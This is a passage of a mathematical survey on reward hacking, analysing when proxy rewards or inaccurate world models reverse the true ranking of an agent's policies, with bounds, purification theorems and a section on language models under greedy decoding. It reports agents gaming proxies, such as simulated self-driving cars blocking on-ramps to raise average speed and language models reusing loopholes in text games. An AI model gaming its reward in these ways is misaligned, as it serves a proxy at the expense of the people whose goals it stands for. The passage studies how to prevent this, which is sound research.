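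*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives such a limit for agents that plan with an inaccurate model. It introduces a tolerance ε and counts a pair of policies only if one scores more than ε higher in the model and the other scores more than ε higher in reality. Such pairs are called ε-exploiting here, and the same test works for a proxy and a true goal. With A, B and C, no pair of policies has both differences above 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 excludes every reversal.

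That doesn't limit the true loss to 0.5. An agent that switches from B to a gamble with a 50.1% chance of A and otherwise C gains only 0.01 on the proxy but loses 0.99 on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues mention a looser definition, with a margin only for the true values, that would count this pair.

For reward errors, a limit follows from the visit counts. Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most κ for every action in every state. A policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its proxy value and true value differ by at most κ/(1 − γ). Now suppose the agent switches from π′ to π, gaining proxy value and losing true value. The gain and the loss together are

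[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π′)] + [J_true(π′) − J_true(π)]
= [J_proxy(π) − J_true(π)] + [J_true(π′) − J_proxy(π′)]
≤ 2κ/(1 − γ).

The gain and the loss therefore can't both exceed κ/(1 − γ), and the loss alone can't exceed twice that. In the two-state example, the rewards differ by 0.4 in one entry and γ is one half, so κ/(1 − γ) gives a tolerance of 0.8. The value pairs show that a tolerance of 0.3 is enough.

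*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a limit on the error in any policy's value caused by errors in the rewards and transition probabilities. When only the rewards are wrong, the limit reduces to κ/(1 − γ). The paper also shows that an agent trained to the optimum on the approximation loses at most twice the limit.

Errors in the transition probabilities are more damaging, because they accumulate. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. In the worst case, the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step in reality, while in the model it falls with probability δ at each step into a state where it earns nothing more. The error in value is then

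h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*:

H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is no longer than H, no pair of policies exceeds the tolerance. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (1.1 + √40.81)/2, or about 3.7 steps. With a reward error of 0.01 and the same tolerance, it would be 10 steps. The table shows how the two limits grow:

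| Effective horizon | Limit for a reward error of 0.01 | Limit for a model error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 49.7 |

At a horizon of 100, the highest possible value is 100. The limit for the reward error is 1% of that, while the limit for the model error is almost half. Both limits are tight, meaning some environment reaches them, but a particular environment may fall far below them.

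### Proxies that are accurate for familiar behaviour

These limits are of little use for a proxy that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few situations, because κ is the largest error anywhere. Such a proxy can still produce very poor policies, although *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore good behaviour.

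*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind, which the paper represents by a base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have correlation r > 0 with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. Unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this one does not count reversals between other policies.

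In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when the self-driving cars drive like people. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid such outcomes by staying close enough to the base policy. Measure value as average discounted reward per step. Let p be the agent's gain in proxy value over the base policy, and t its gain in true value, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average, over the base policy's visits, of the squared relative change in how often the agent visits each state and action. Then

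t ≥ [ p − √((1 − r²)D) ] / r.

For example, if r is 0.8, D is 0.25 and p is 0.4, the true value rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the agent moves further, to D = 1, and raises p only to 0.5, the lower limit is −0.125, so the true value may have fallen.

This result suggests penalizing changes in visit counts, whereas the usual penalty for language models penalizes changes in action probabilities. A small change in actions can have large effects over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy had action probabilities similar to the base policy's but gave slightly less insulin, and the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

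Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with chi-squared penalties. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
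| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. With the penalty on visit counts, every agent did better than its base policy, though in the pandemic simulation the gain was small compared with the gain from training on the true reward. For the language model, the two penalties are identical because each reply is a one-time choice. The researchers used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true goal in that test. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, since the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a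 designer would not have.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They obtain a tighter limit:

t ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(D − p²).

The idea is to split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Only the remainder can lower the true reward, and the change in behaviour that raised the proxy value does not affect the remainder. In the first example above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14. But for a positive p, both limits are above zero in exactly the same cases, when p² exceeds (1 − r²)D, so the tighter limit guarantees larger gains without proving any additional policy better than the base policy.

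Preparing for the worst case can also lower the actual true reward. In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues improved the worst-case score from about −19,600 with the earlier method to −268. On the actual true reward, their main method did better than the earlier one in the pandemic and glucose simulations but worse in the other three environments. In traffic, it scored −750, compared with −666 for the earlier method and −1,004 for the base policy.

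Neither limit applies if the agent does things that the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain the rewards for them. In the traffic simulation, about 0.04% of the earlier method's visits were to such states and actions. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case score because the true reward in them could be arbitrarily bad.

Forbidding randomization can make these guarantees much harder to obtain. Suppose a base policy gives a particular answer 1% of the time, and a deterministic agent always gives it. Then D is 99. If the correlation is 0.8, neither limit guarantees any improvement unless the answer scores about six standard deviations above average on the proxy.

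## What changes when the agent has only finitely many behaviours?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer who optimizes a reward function has to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the agent's policies or how far it optimizes. One way to limit the policies is to allow only finitely many. A memoryless agent that can't randomize has finitely many policies in any finite environment. It chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so it has |A|^|S| policies. That is four policies in the two-state example and about a million in an environment with 20 states and two actions.

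According to Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, if a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, then for any true goal there is a nontrivial proxy that has no reversals with the true goal on that set and is not equivalent to it. The published statement has an exception, but the proof works for most sets and shows where such proxies come from.

### Stopping at the first tie

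If the true goal is trivial, any nontrivial proxy will do. Otherwise, we can change the true goal's rewards gradually until each has the opposite sign. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so it changes gradually too. By the end, every two policies that the true goal ranks strictly have swapped places, so each such pair must tie at some point. There are only finitely many pairs, so there is a first moment at which one of them ties. We take the rewards at that moment as the proxy. No pair has swapped yet, so the proxy doesn't reverse any of the true goal's rankings, but it isn't equivalent to the true goal because it ties two policies that the true goal separates.

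The route must avoid rewards that are trivial on the set, or the first tie might be between all the policies at once. The most direct route fails because it shrinks every reward to zero before building it up again with the opposite sign, so no policies tie until all the rewards are zero, when they all do.

Whether a detour exists depends on how many reward functions are trivial. Two policies tie when the rewards satisfy one linear equation, J(π) = J(π′). If there were only three rewards to set, one equation would describe a plane, which every route from one side to the other would have to cross. Two independent equations would describe a line, which a route can go around. The same holds with more rewards.

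Skalse and colleagues assume that any two policies with different visit counts give two equations. A reward function is trivial on π and π′ if both policies have the same value c, and they count J(π) = c and J(π′) = c as separate equations. But c can be any number, so the only restriction is J(π) = J(π′).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The simplest counterexample to the original statement has only two policies. If the true goal ranks one above the other, a nontrivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true goal, or reverse their order.

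Larger sets can fail in the same way. If all the visit counts lie on a line, a policy's value is a linear function of its position on that line. The sign of the slope determines the whole ranking, so any two nontrivial objectives rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. For the full set of deterministic memoryless policies, this happens only if the environment has one state and two actions.

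### Safe proxies in the two-state example

Suppose the true goal gives a reward of 3 for leaving state 0, 2 for leaving state 1, 1.1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for staying in state 0. The table compares it with two proxies that differ only in the reward for staying in state 1.

| Policy | True goal (1.1) | Proxy (1) | Proxy (7/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always go to state 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always stay | 1.1 | 1 | 2.33 |
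| always go to state 1 | 3.15 | 3 | 5 |
| always switch | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither proxy has a reversal with the true goal on these four policies. If the designer lowers the reward from 1.1, the first tie is between "always stay" and "always go to state 0", at 1. At 0.9 those two have swapped order, which is a reversal. If the designer raises it instead, the first tie is between "always go to state 1" and "always switch", at 7/3, and at 2.4 those two have swapped order.

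The ranking of these policies depends only on the direction in which value rises in the plane of visit counts. Reversing the true goal rotates this direction by half a turn. The two proxies correspond to the directions at which policies first tie, one for each way of rotating. Any other nontrivial proxy without reversals ranks the four policies the same way as one of these two proxies or the true goal.

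If the other three rewards are correct, a deterministic agent is safe with any reward from 1 to 7/3 for remaining in state 1. If the agent can follow mixtures, only 1.1 is safe. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for remaining there, and the agent follows "always switch" with probability 0.02 and "always go to state 0" otherwise. This mixture is worth 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.08 under both objectives. An agent that changes to it from "always stay" gains 0.08 on the proxy and loses 0.02 on the true goal. In any reversal between these two objectives, the agent loses at most 0.15 on the true goal.

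The proxy with a reward of 7/3 can do more damage, even when the agent is deterministic. It gives the best policy the same value as "always go to state 1", so an agent that fully optimizes it may end up with a true value of 3.15 instead of 5. Theorem 2 guarantees that the designer can drop some distinction between policies, but that distinction may be important.

The designer also can't choose freely which policies to tie. Following "always stay" with probability 3/4 and "always switch" otherwise gives the same visit counts as tossing a fair coin between the other two policies. Every reward function therefore satisfies

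¾ J(stay) + ¼ J(switch) = ½ J(go to 0) + ½ J(go to 1).

If three of these values are equal, the fourth must be equal. Skalse and colleagues also found this by computer. The equation also rules out a proxy that ties "always stay" with "always go to state 1" and keeps the rest of the order. If both were worth more than "always go to state 0", "always switch" would have to be the worst, but it is the best under the true reward. Of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, only 12 come from a reward function.

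Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such limits more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They give a similar example with four policies, three acceptable and one bad, in which any reward function that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the bad one optimal. A reward function can still rank the three above the bad one if the three needn't be equally good. They also give an efficient algorithm that takes a desired ranking of policies and either finds a reward function that produces it or shows that none exists. A designer could use this to check whether a particular tie is possible.

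### Proxies that only merge distinctions

A proxy is a simplification of the true goal if it ties at least one pair of policies that the true goal ranks strictly, but never reverses the true goal's rankings or breaks its ties. For the cleaning robot, counting rooms is a simplification of the true goal (1, 1.5, 2), which gives all eight behaviours different values. If the owner values all rooms equally, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe but isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen.

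Simplifying a goal in stages is safe, because a simplification of a simplification is also a simplification of the original goal. The absence of reversals doesn't carry over in this way, as the robot's proxies (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) showed. That example is consistent with the safety of simplifying in stages, because neither proxy was a simplification of the objective before it.

Two simplifications of the same goal also have no reversals with each other. If one of them ranks π above π′, the true goal must too, so the other simplification can't rank π′ higher. Designers who find a reversal between two candidate proxies therefore know that at least one of them is not a simplification of the true goal, even if they don't know what that goal is.

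Theorem 3 determines when a nontrivial simplification exists on a finite set. First, group together the policies that tie under the true goal. Within each group, subtract the visit counts of one policy from those of the others. Let k be the number of independent directions among all these differences, and let d be the dimension of the visit counts of the whole set. A nontrivial simplification exists exactly when

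k ≤ d − 2.

A simplification must preserve every existing tie, so its value can't change in any of the k directions. That leaves d − k dimensions in which the designer can vary the reward. If one dimension is left, the designer can only multiply the true goal by a constant. A positive constant gives an equivalent objective, a negative one reverses the ranking, and zero makes the proxy trivial. If at least two are left, the designer can rotate the goal towards its opposite while keeping the old ties, and stop at the first new tie.

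The formula's result depends on how "dimension" is defined. Skalse and colleagues define it as the number of linearly independent vectors, which gives the wrong answer for two policies with different values. There are no ties between these policies, so k is 0. Their visit counts differ but have the same sum, 1/(1 − γ), so neither set of counts is a multiple of the other, and d is 2. By the formula, a nontrivial simplification then exists. But the only way to simplify is to give the two policies equal value, which makes the proxy trivial.

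The formula works if d is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the visit counts (1 for a line, 2 for a plane). With two policies, d is then 1 and the condition becomes 0 ≤ −1, which is false, as it should be. The published proof works with this definition. A corollary says that every true goal without ties has a nontrivial simplification. This also fails for two policies, and it needs the added requirement that the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

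The two-state example is a second check. Its four visit counts lie in a plane, so d is 2, although three of them are linearly independent. The proxy that pays 1 for remaining in state 1 has one tie, so k is 1. If d were the number of independent vectors, the designer could simplify this proxy further, since 1 ≤ 3 − 2. With the corrected dimension, the condition is 1 ≤ 0, so no further simplification exists. The equation for the four values confirms this, since adding a third policy to the tie or tying the other two policies with each other makes all four values equal.

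The robot's behaviours can be described by the rooms cleaned instead of by visit counts. The eight behaviours are then the corners of a cube, and d is 3. If all rooms are worth the same, the ties between single rooms already give two independent directions, so k is 2 and there is no nontrivial simplification. A safe proxy for this owner must either be equivalent to the true goal or break a tie, as (1, 1, 0) does.

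### How much can a proxy leave out?

Theorem 2 would have little practical use if all the safe proxies it provides were tiny variations on the true goal, but only some are. If the true goal has a tie between two behaviours, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can break it without reversing the order of any two behaviours. If it has no ties, the rewards have to change enough to create one, and that change can be small or large. In the two-state example, the designer can lower one reward from 1.1 to 1 or raise it to 7/3. The robot's proxy (1, 1, 0) ignores a whole room, which is a third of what the owner cares about.

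A proxy that omits some rooms and scores the others at their true worth is safe exactly when the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the smallest nonzero difference in worth between two sets of included rooms. If they are worth more, then adding all of them to the less valuable of two included sets that differ by this smallest amount makes that set truly better than the other, but the proxy still ranks it lower.

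This condition can fail even when the proxy omits only the least valuable room. Let the true goal be (1, 1.5, 2) for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and let the proxy be (0, 1.5, 2), which omits the attic. The smallest difference between sets of included rooms is 0.5, between the bedroom and the kitchen, which is less than the attic's value of 1. The proxy therefore has a reversal. It ranks the kitchen above the attic and bedroom together, although the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two are worth 2.5. If the designer also sets the bedroom and kitchen both to 1, the reversal disappears, and (0, 1, 1) is a simplification of the true goal. This second proxy is less accurate but safer, because it no longer ranks the kitchen above the bedroom based on a difference smaller than the attic's value.

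With n equally valuable rooms, the smallest difference is the value of one room. A proxy can omit one room, but if it omits two, it ranks cleaning one included room above cleaning both omitted ones. The one room it can omit is worth a third of the total in a house with three rooms, a tenth with ten rooms, and 1% with a hundred.

This is a problem for designers who want to specify a narrow task. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on open sets implies that an agent that can randomize freely cannot be rewarded for a single task without risking behaviour that goes against people's broader values. A deterministic robot rewarded for the attic alone is safe only if the attic matters at least as much as all the other rooms combined, and few narrow tasks matter as much as everything else the agent could affect.

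Errors in the worth of each room also become more dangerous as the number of rooms grows. Suppose each room is truly worth 1, but its proxy value can be wrong by up to 20% in either direction. In a three-room house this is harmless, because two rooms score at least 1.6 and one scores at most 1.2. In a ten-room house, five rooms might score 0.8 each and four others 1.2 each. The proxy would then rank the four rooms, at 4.8, above the five, at 4.0. In a house with n rooms, such errors can't cause a reversal if they are at most 1/n when n is odd, or 1/(n − 1) when n is even. For ten rooms the limit is about 11%.

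The limits are tighter still if the rooms are worth different amounts. Ten rooms can be combined in 1,024 ways. If the rooms are worth 15 in total, the values of these combinations lie between 0 and 15, so at least two of them differ by less than 0.015. Unless those two tie, an error of 0.015 in the worth of a single room can reverse their order. The owner would lose less than 0.015 from that reversal, but it still counts under the strict definition.

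The geometry of such comparisons also appears in algebra and probability theory. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* treats a list of n values as a point in n-dimensional space. For any two sets with no items in common, the points where both sets have the same total value form a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the space into regions, and Maclagan shows that each region corresponds to one strict ranking of all the sets. For the robot, a proxy has a reversal exactly when some boundary lies strictly between it and the true goal.

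Rooms that two sets share add the same amount to both and cancel out, so with three rooms a designer needs to compare only 6 pairs of room sets instead of 28. With ten rooms, the designer needs to compare 28,501 pairs instead of more than half a million. But a proxy might order any of those pairs differently from the true goal. The worry that safe proxies are nearly identical to the true goal is therefore exaggerated for small sets of behaviours and mostly justified for large ones.

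### Infinite sets of policies

With infinitely many policies there may be no first tie, because some pair may swap after an arbitrarily small change in the rewards. In the two-state example, consider an agent that ignores its current state and goes to state 1 with probability x at every step. Take the true goal that pays 1.1 for remaining in state 1 and the proxy that pays 1. The agent's values are

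J_proxy = 1 + 6x − 4x² and J_true = 1 + 6.05x − 3.9x².

The proxy value is highest at x = 0.75, and the true value at about x = 0.776. Between these two points, increasing x lowers the proxy value and raises the true value, so there are reversals. This set of policies is a curve in a two-dimensional square, so it contains no open set and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Any two nontrivial objectives that are not equivalent on it still have a reversal. The value is always a quadratic or linear function of x, so two such objectives can avoid reversals only if they rise and fall together.

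If the agent can only set x to a multiple of 0.1, it has eleven policies, and the proxy never reverses the true goal's ranking of any two. If the agent can use multiples of 0.01, reversals return. For example, the proxy ranks 0.75 above 0.77, but the true goal ranks 0.77 higher. Nearly all the policies in both sets are randomized, so the reversals come from being able to adjust the odds finely, not from randomness itself.

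Some infinite sets allow safe proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true goal, such as the earlier set of one policy and all mixtures of two worse ones. Skalse and colleagues have no general rule for which infinite sets allow such proxies.

An agent that is forbidden to randomize still has infinitely many policies if it can use its whole history, or if its state includes a continuous sensor reading.

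### Wrong models of the world

Theorem 2 has no counterpart for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. The proof turns a reward function into its opposite, but a transition function has no opposite because probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. Value is also a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so the argument about planes and lines doesn't apply.

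*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no such guarantee holds in general, using the earlier example of three policies that every model ranks in the same order. The visit counts of these policies never lie on one line, but no safe model ranks the policies differently from reality.

The guarantee fails harmlessly here, since every model is safe for choosing among those three policies. With other finite sets, a model can still lead the agent to a bad choice. If the agent in front of the door had only the two behaviours that its model ranked wrongly, it would still choose the worse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a model that is safe but neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment.

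A finite set of policies does guarantee that a sufficiently accurate model is safe. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between the true values of two policies in the set. If the model gets every value right to within g/2, it can't rank a worse policy strictly above a better one. The four deterministic policies in the two-state example have true values of 1, 1.1, 3.15 and 5, so g is 0.1 and the model's values can be off by up to 0.05. Lobel and Parr's bound on value error guarantees this accuracy if the model assigns at most 0.8% probability to the wrong next state after any action. The same test works for errors in a proxy. But if the agent can choose its actions' probabilities freely, some of its policies differ in value by arbitrarily little, so there is no smallest difference from which to set a margin for error.

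## Can a deterministic agent make the same trades in a rich environment?

A deterministic agent can't randomize, but it can vary its choices according to features of its situation that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the agent that chooses between A, B and C is equally likely to start on any day of the week, and the day has no effect on its rewards. If it follows A from Monday to Thursday and C from Friday to Sunday, it follows A with probability 4/7, or about 0.57. This lies between the break-even probabilities of B, which are 0.5 under the proxy and 0.6 under the true goal. The weekly rule is worth about 5.71 under both objectives, so switching to it from B gains 0.71 on the proxy and loses 0.29 on the true goal.

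Seven is the smallest number of equally likely values that allows this. Suppose a signal has n such values, and the agent changes its rule to follow B on m fewer values and A on k more. Its proxy value changes by (10k − 5m)/n and its true value by (10k − 6m)/n. The proxy value rises while the true value falls only if k/m is strictly between 0.5 and 0.6, and the smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are k = 4 and m = 7. A signal with more than seven values also works, because the agent can keep following B on the extra ones.

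With six values, the agent has 729 deterministic rules and no reversals. With seven, it has 2,187 rules and the proxy is no longer safe, although the guarantee for finite sets means that some other proxy is safe. If the values are not equally likely, even two can be enough to make the proxy unsafe. For example, if it rains on 55% of days, the agent can follow A when it rains and C when it doesn't.

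A deterministic agent can reproduce any gamble if it observes a continuous signal. For example, if a clock reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that follows A when the reading is below p and C otherwise follows A with probability exactly p.

An agent that acts over time can use a new reading at each step. In the two-state example, the memoryless policy that matched an even mixture of "always stay" and "always go to state 1" left state 0 with probability 1/3. A deterministic agent can leave state 0 whenever the current reading is below 1/3. Under the original rewards, it earns 2, as the mixture does.

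An agent that can count its steps doesn't need a signal. Suppose γ is one half and the agent chooses again at every step, earning half the listed value of A, B or C each time. Following one behaviour for ever then earns its listed value in total. If the agent follows A at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, and C at all other steps, it earns 5 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = 40/7, the same as with the weekly rule. When γ is at least one half, some timetable matches any given probability, because all later steps together always have at least as much weight as the current one. *Optimal Random Taxation* (2026) similarly replaces lotteries in economics with deterministic plans that vary over time when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

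### An exact theorem for continuous environments

The day of the week and the clock reading don't affect the rewards in these examples, but most sensor readings matter to the task, which makes imitation harder. Suppose a robot measures how dirty the kitchen is, as a number x equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then decides whether to clean it. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning, while the true goal gives 2x because cleaning a dirtier kitchen is more valuable.

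A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to clean earns 0.5 on average under both objectives. If it instead cleans whenever x is below 0.5, it still earns 0.5 on the proxy but only 0.25 on the true goal. It can match the coin on both by cleaning when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, because this range contains half of the readings and the average of 2x within it is 1.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that a deterministic rule of this kind exists far more generally. They call an environment atomless if no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after any action:

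μ(s) = 0 and P(s′|s,a) = 0 for all states s and s′ and all actions a.

In an atomless environment with any finite number of bounded reward functions, for every policy there is a deterministic memoryless policy with exactly the same value under each reward function. This holds even if the original policy randomizes and uses its whole history. The result assumes a fixed starting distribution and a discount factor below 1.

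The result fails in environments with finitely many states and actions, where deterministic memoryless policies have only finitely many value pairs.

### The case of a single decision

The theorem comes from a result that the Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. His result concerns several quantities spread unevenly over a space, with no lump of any quantity at a single point. Each part of the space has a list of how much of each quantity it contains, and Lyapunov proved that the set of all these lists is convex. The empty part contains none of any quantity and the whole space contains all of each, so for any fraction c, some part contains exactly the fraction c of every quantity. For the robot, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 is such a part, with c equal to one half.

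Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) applied this to statistics in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*. A statistician sees an observation from one of finitely many known distributions, without knowing which, and chooses one of finitely many decisions. If the distributions are atomless, for any randomized decision rule there is a deterministic one with the same expected loss under every distribution. They drew the same conclusion for a player in a zero-sum game who makes an observation before choosing a move.

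The proof first reduces the problem to rules that use only finitely many probabilities. The lists of expected losses that the statistician can achieve form a closed, bounded convex set, so each list is a weighted average of finitely many extreme points. An extreme point is one that doesn't lie inside any segment within the set, such as a corner of a polygon.

Only deterministic rules produce extreme points. If a rule randomizes on observations that matter, the statistician can shift a little probability from one decision to another, or the reverse. These two changes move the list of losses in opposite directions, so the original list is in the middle of a segment and isn't an extreme point. Averaging the deterministic rules that produce the extreme points gives a rule with the original losses. This rule divides the observations into finitely many pieces and uses fixed probabilities on each.

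Suppose the rule makes decision 1 with probability 0.3 and decision 2 with probability 0.7 throughout one piece. By Lyapunov's theorem, the statistician can cut this piece in two so that one part contains exactly 30% of every quantity that affects the losses. If the rule instead always makes decision 1 in that part and decision 2 in the other, every expected loss stays the same. Doing this for every piece removes all the randomness.

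*On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extended the result to infinite sets of decisions and to all measurable loss functions. *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2017) extended it to conditional expectations, so that a deterministic rule can match the randomized one separately for each value of some coarser piece of information.

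### From one decision to many

When an agent acts repeatedly, changing its action in one state also changes how often it visits the others, so dividing up the states one piece at a time no longer works. Feinberg and Piunovskiy showed in 2002 that deterministic policies are sufficient if they can depend on the time step. Their 2018 proof shows that this dependence is unnecessary, using geometric arguments instead of Lyapunov's theorem.

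The visit-count formula turns any policy into a memoryless one with the same values, so we only need to remove the randomness. With one objective, we can start from one deterministic policy and switch to a second on a gradually growing set of states. Because no single state has positive probability, the value changes continuously and takes every value between those of the two policies. In the original two-state example, changing the always-stay policy's action in state 0 makes the value jump from 1 to 3.

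With two objectives, the attainable value pairs form a convex region of the plane. A policy on the region's boundary maximizes some weighted sum of the two objectives. Among the policies that maximize this sum, the value of one objective determines the value of the other, so the argument for a single objective also applies here.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy start with two deterministic policies and a desired value pair that lies between theirs. They gradually take away the agent's choice between the two policies, on more and more of the states. The region of attainable pairs shrinks continuously, and at some point the desired pair lies on its boundary, where the boundary argument provides a deterministic policy. They repeat this reasoning to add further objectives one at a time.

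### Reversals survive a ban on randomizing

By the theorem, an agent in an atomless environment can achieve the same pairs of proxy and true-goal values with or without randomization. If switching from one randomized policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true goal, there are two deterministic memoryless policies with the same four values. Banning randomization therefore doesn't eliminate the gain in the proxy or reduce the loss in the true goal.

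The deterministic policies' value pairs also form a convex set, so the earlier argument about lines and triangles applies to them. In an atomless environment, a proxy that is safe for all deterministic policies must be equivalent to the true goal, unless one of the two is trivial. Reversals arise easily, as the cleaning robot with the dirt sensor shows. Cleaning when x is above 0.5 is worth 0.5 on the proxy and 0.75 on the true goal, while cleaning when x is below 0.6 is worth 0.6 on the proxy and 0.36 on the true goal.

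An average budget can be treated as a third objective. In the earlier example with a limit on the average cost, a deterministic agent chose B because it had no way to follow A only some of the time. If it can see a clock, it can follow A for 5/9 of the readings and C for the rest, making the same harmful trade as the randomized agent.

The usual penalty for moving away from a base policy works differently, because it depends on how random the agent is in each situation and is not an average of fixed rewards. In the earlier example, a deterministic agent could use a clock to follow A, B and C in the same proportions as the randomized agent. But its penalty would be about 4.5 higher, because it would put all its probability on one behaviour at each clock reading. It does better by always following B, so a ban on randomizing would still prevent the trade, even though the deterministic agent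 could make it.

### Limits of the theorem

The deterministic policy's results depend on the starting distribution. If the agent with the weekly rule works only at weekends, it always follows C and earns nothing, while an agent with a coin would still follow A with probability 4/7. A deterministic agent can therefore behave very differently if it is tested under one distribution and deployed under another, while a randomized agent with the same test results would not.

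The theorem also matches only a finite number of objectives at once. Suppose the agent follows A when the clock reading is below 0.55, and a further objective gives a reward of 1 for following A at exactly those readings. The deterministic agent gets 0.55 on this objective, while an agent that ignores the clock and follows A with probability 0.55 gets about 0.30. The two agents have different visit counts, even though they have the same proxy value and the same true value. In *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) give counterexamples for infinitely many distributions. The theorem's restriction to finitely many objectives doesn't help a designer who worries about one proxy and one true goal.

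Models of physical systems are often atomless. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, call atomlessness a mild assumption in practice, because physical systems usually contain continuous noise. A digital sensor is never exactly atomless, because it has finitely many readings, but it can come close. If a clock shows only seconds, an agent can use its 60 equally likely values to match any probability to within 1/120. For a gamble between A and C, this changes each objective's value by at most about 0.08, so reversals with larger margins remain. For games in which players observe signals, *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games* (2021) proves that a weak atomless assumption is enough for an approximate deterministic substitute to exist.

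The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but an agent may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it. The weekly rule is simple, but other cases may require the agent to divide its states into many small regions. In finite problems with constraints, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. For continuous problems, Rozada and colleagues use the convexity of the value pairs to design a search method, which they test on robot navigation and fluid control.

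The proof that the method converges assumes that an action's value, with a small penalty for large actions, is a concave function of the action. A gamble between two actions is then never better than taking their average, weighted by the odds. An agent in such a problem has little reason to divide its states finely, so the method's success is weak evidence that training would discover rules like the weekly one.

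### Language models without sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, then usually samples one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

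Greedy decoding makes the model's choice of token deterministic, but its inputs still vary. Users phrase the same request differently, and a prompt may contain a date, a name or the contents of a file. Most long prompts are so unlikely to recur exactly that the environment is close to atomless. A model that follows A on 55% of inputs and C on the rest has the same expected values as the harmful gamble, even if it always gives the same answer to the same input.

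Changes in input affect reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play series of text games that contained a loophole. The models often needed several games to find it, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. They also hacked more or less often depending on how the prompt described the opponent.

The theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy matches a sampled one, but greedy decoding generally produces a different policy. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and picks the hack with probability 0.55 on every input, greedy decoding makes it hack every time, whereas at 0.45 it never hacks. Turning off sampling can therefore make the behaviour better or worse.

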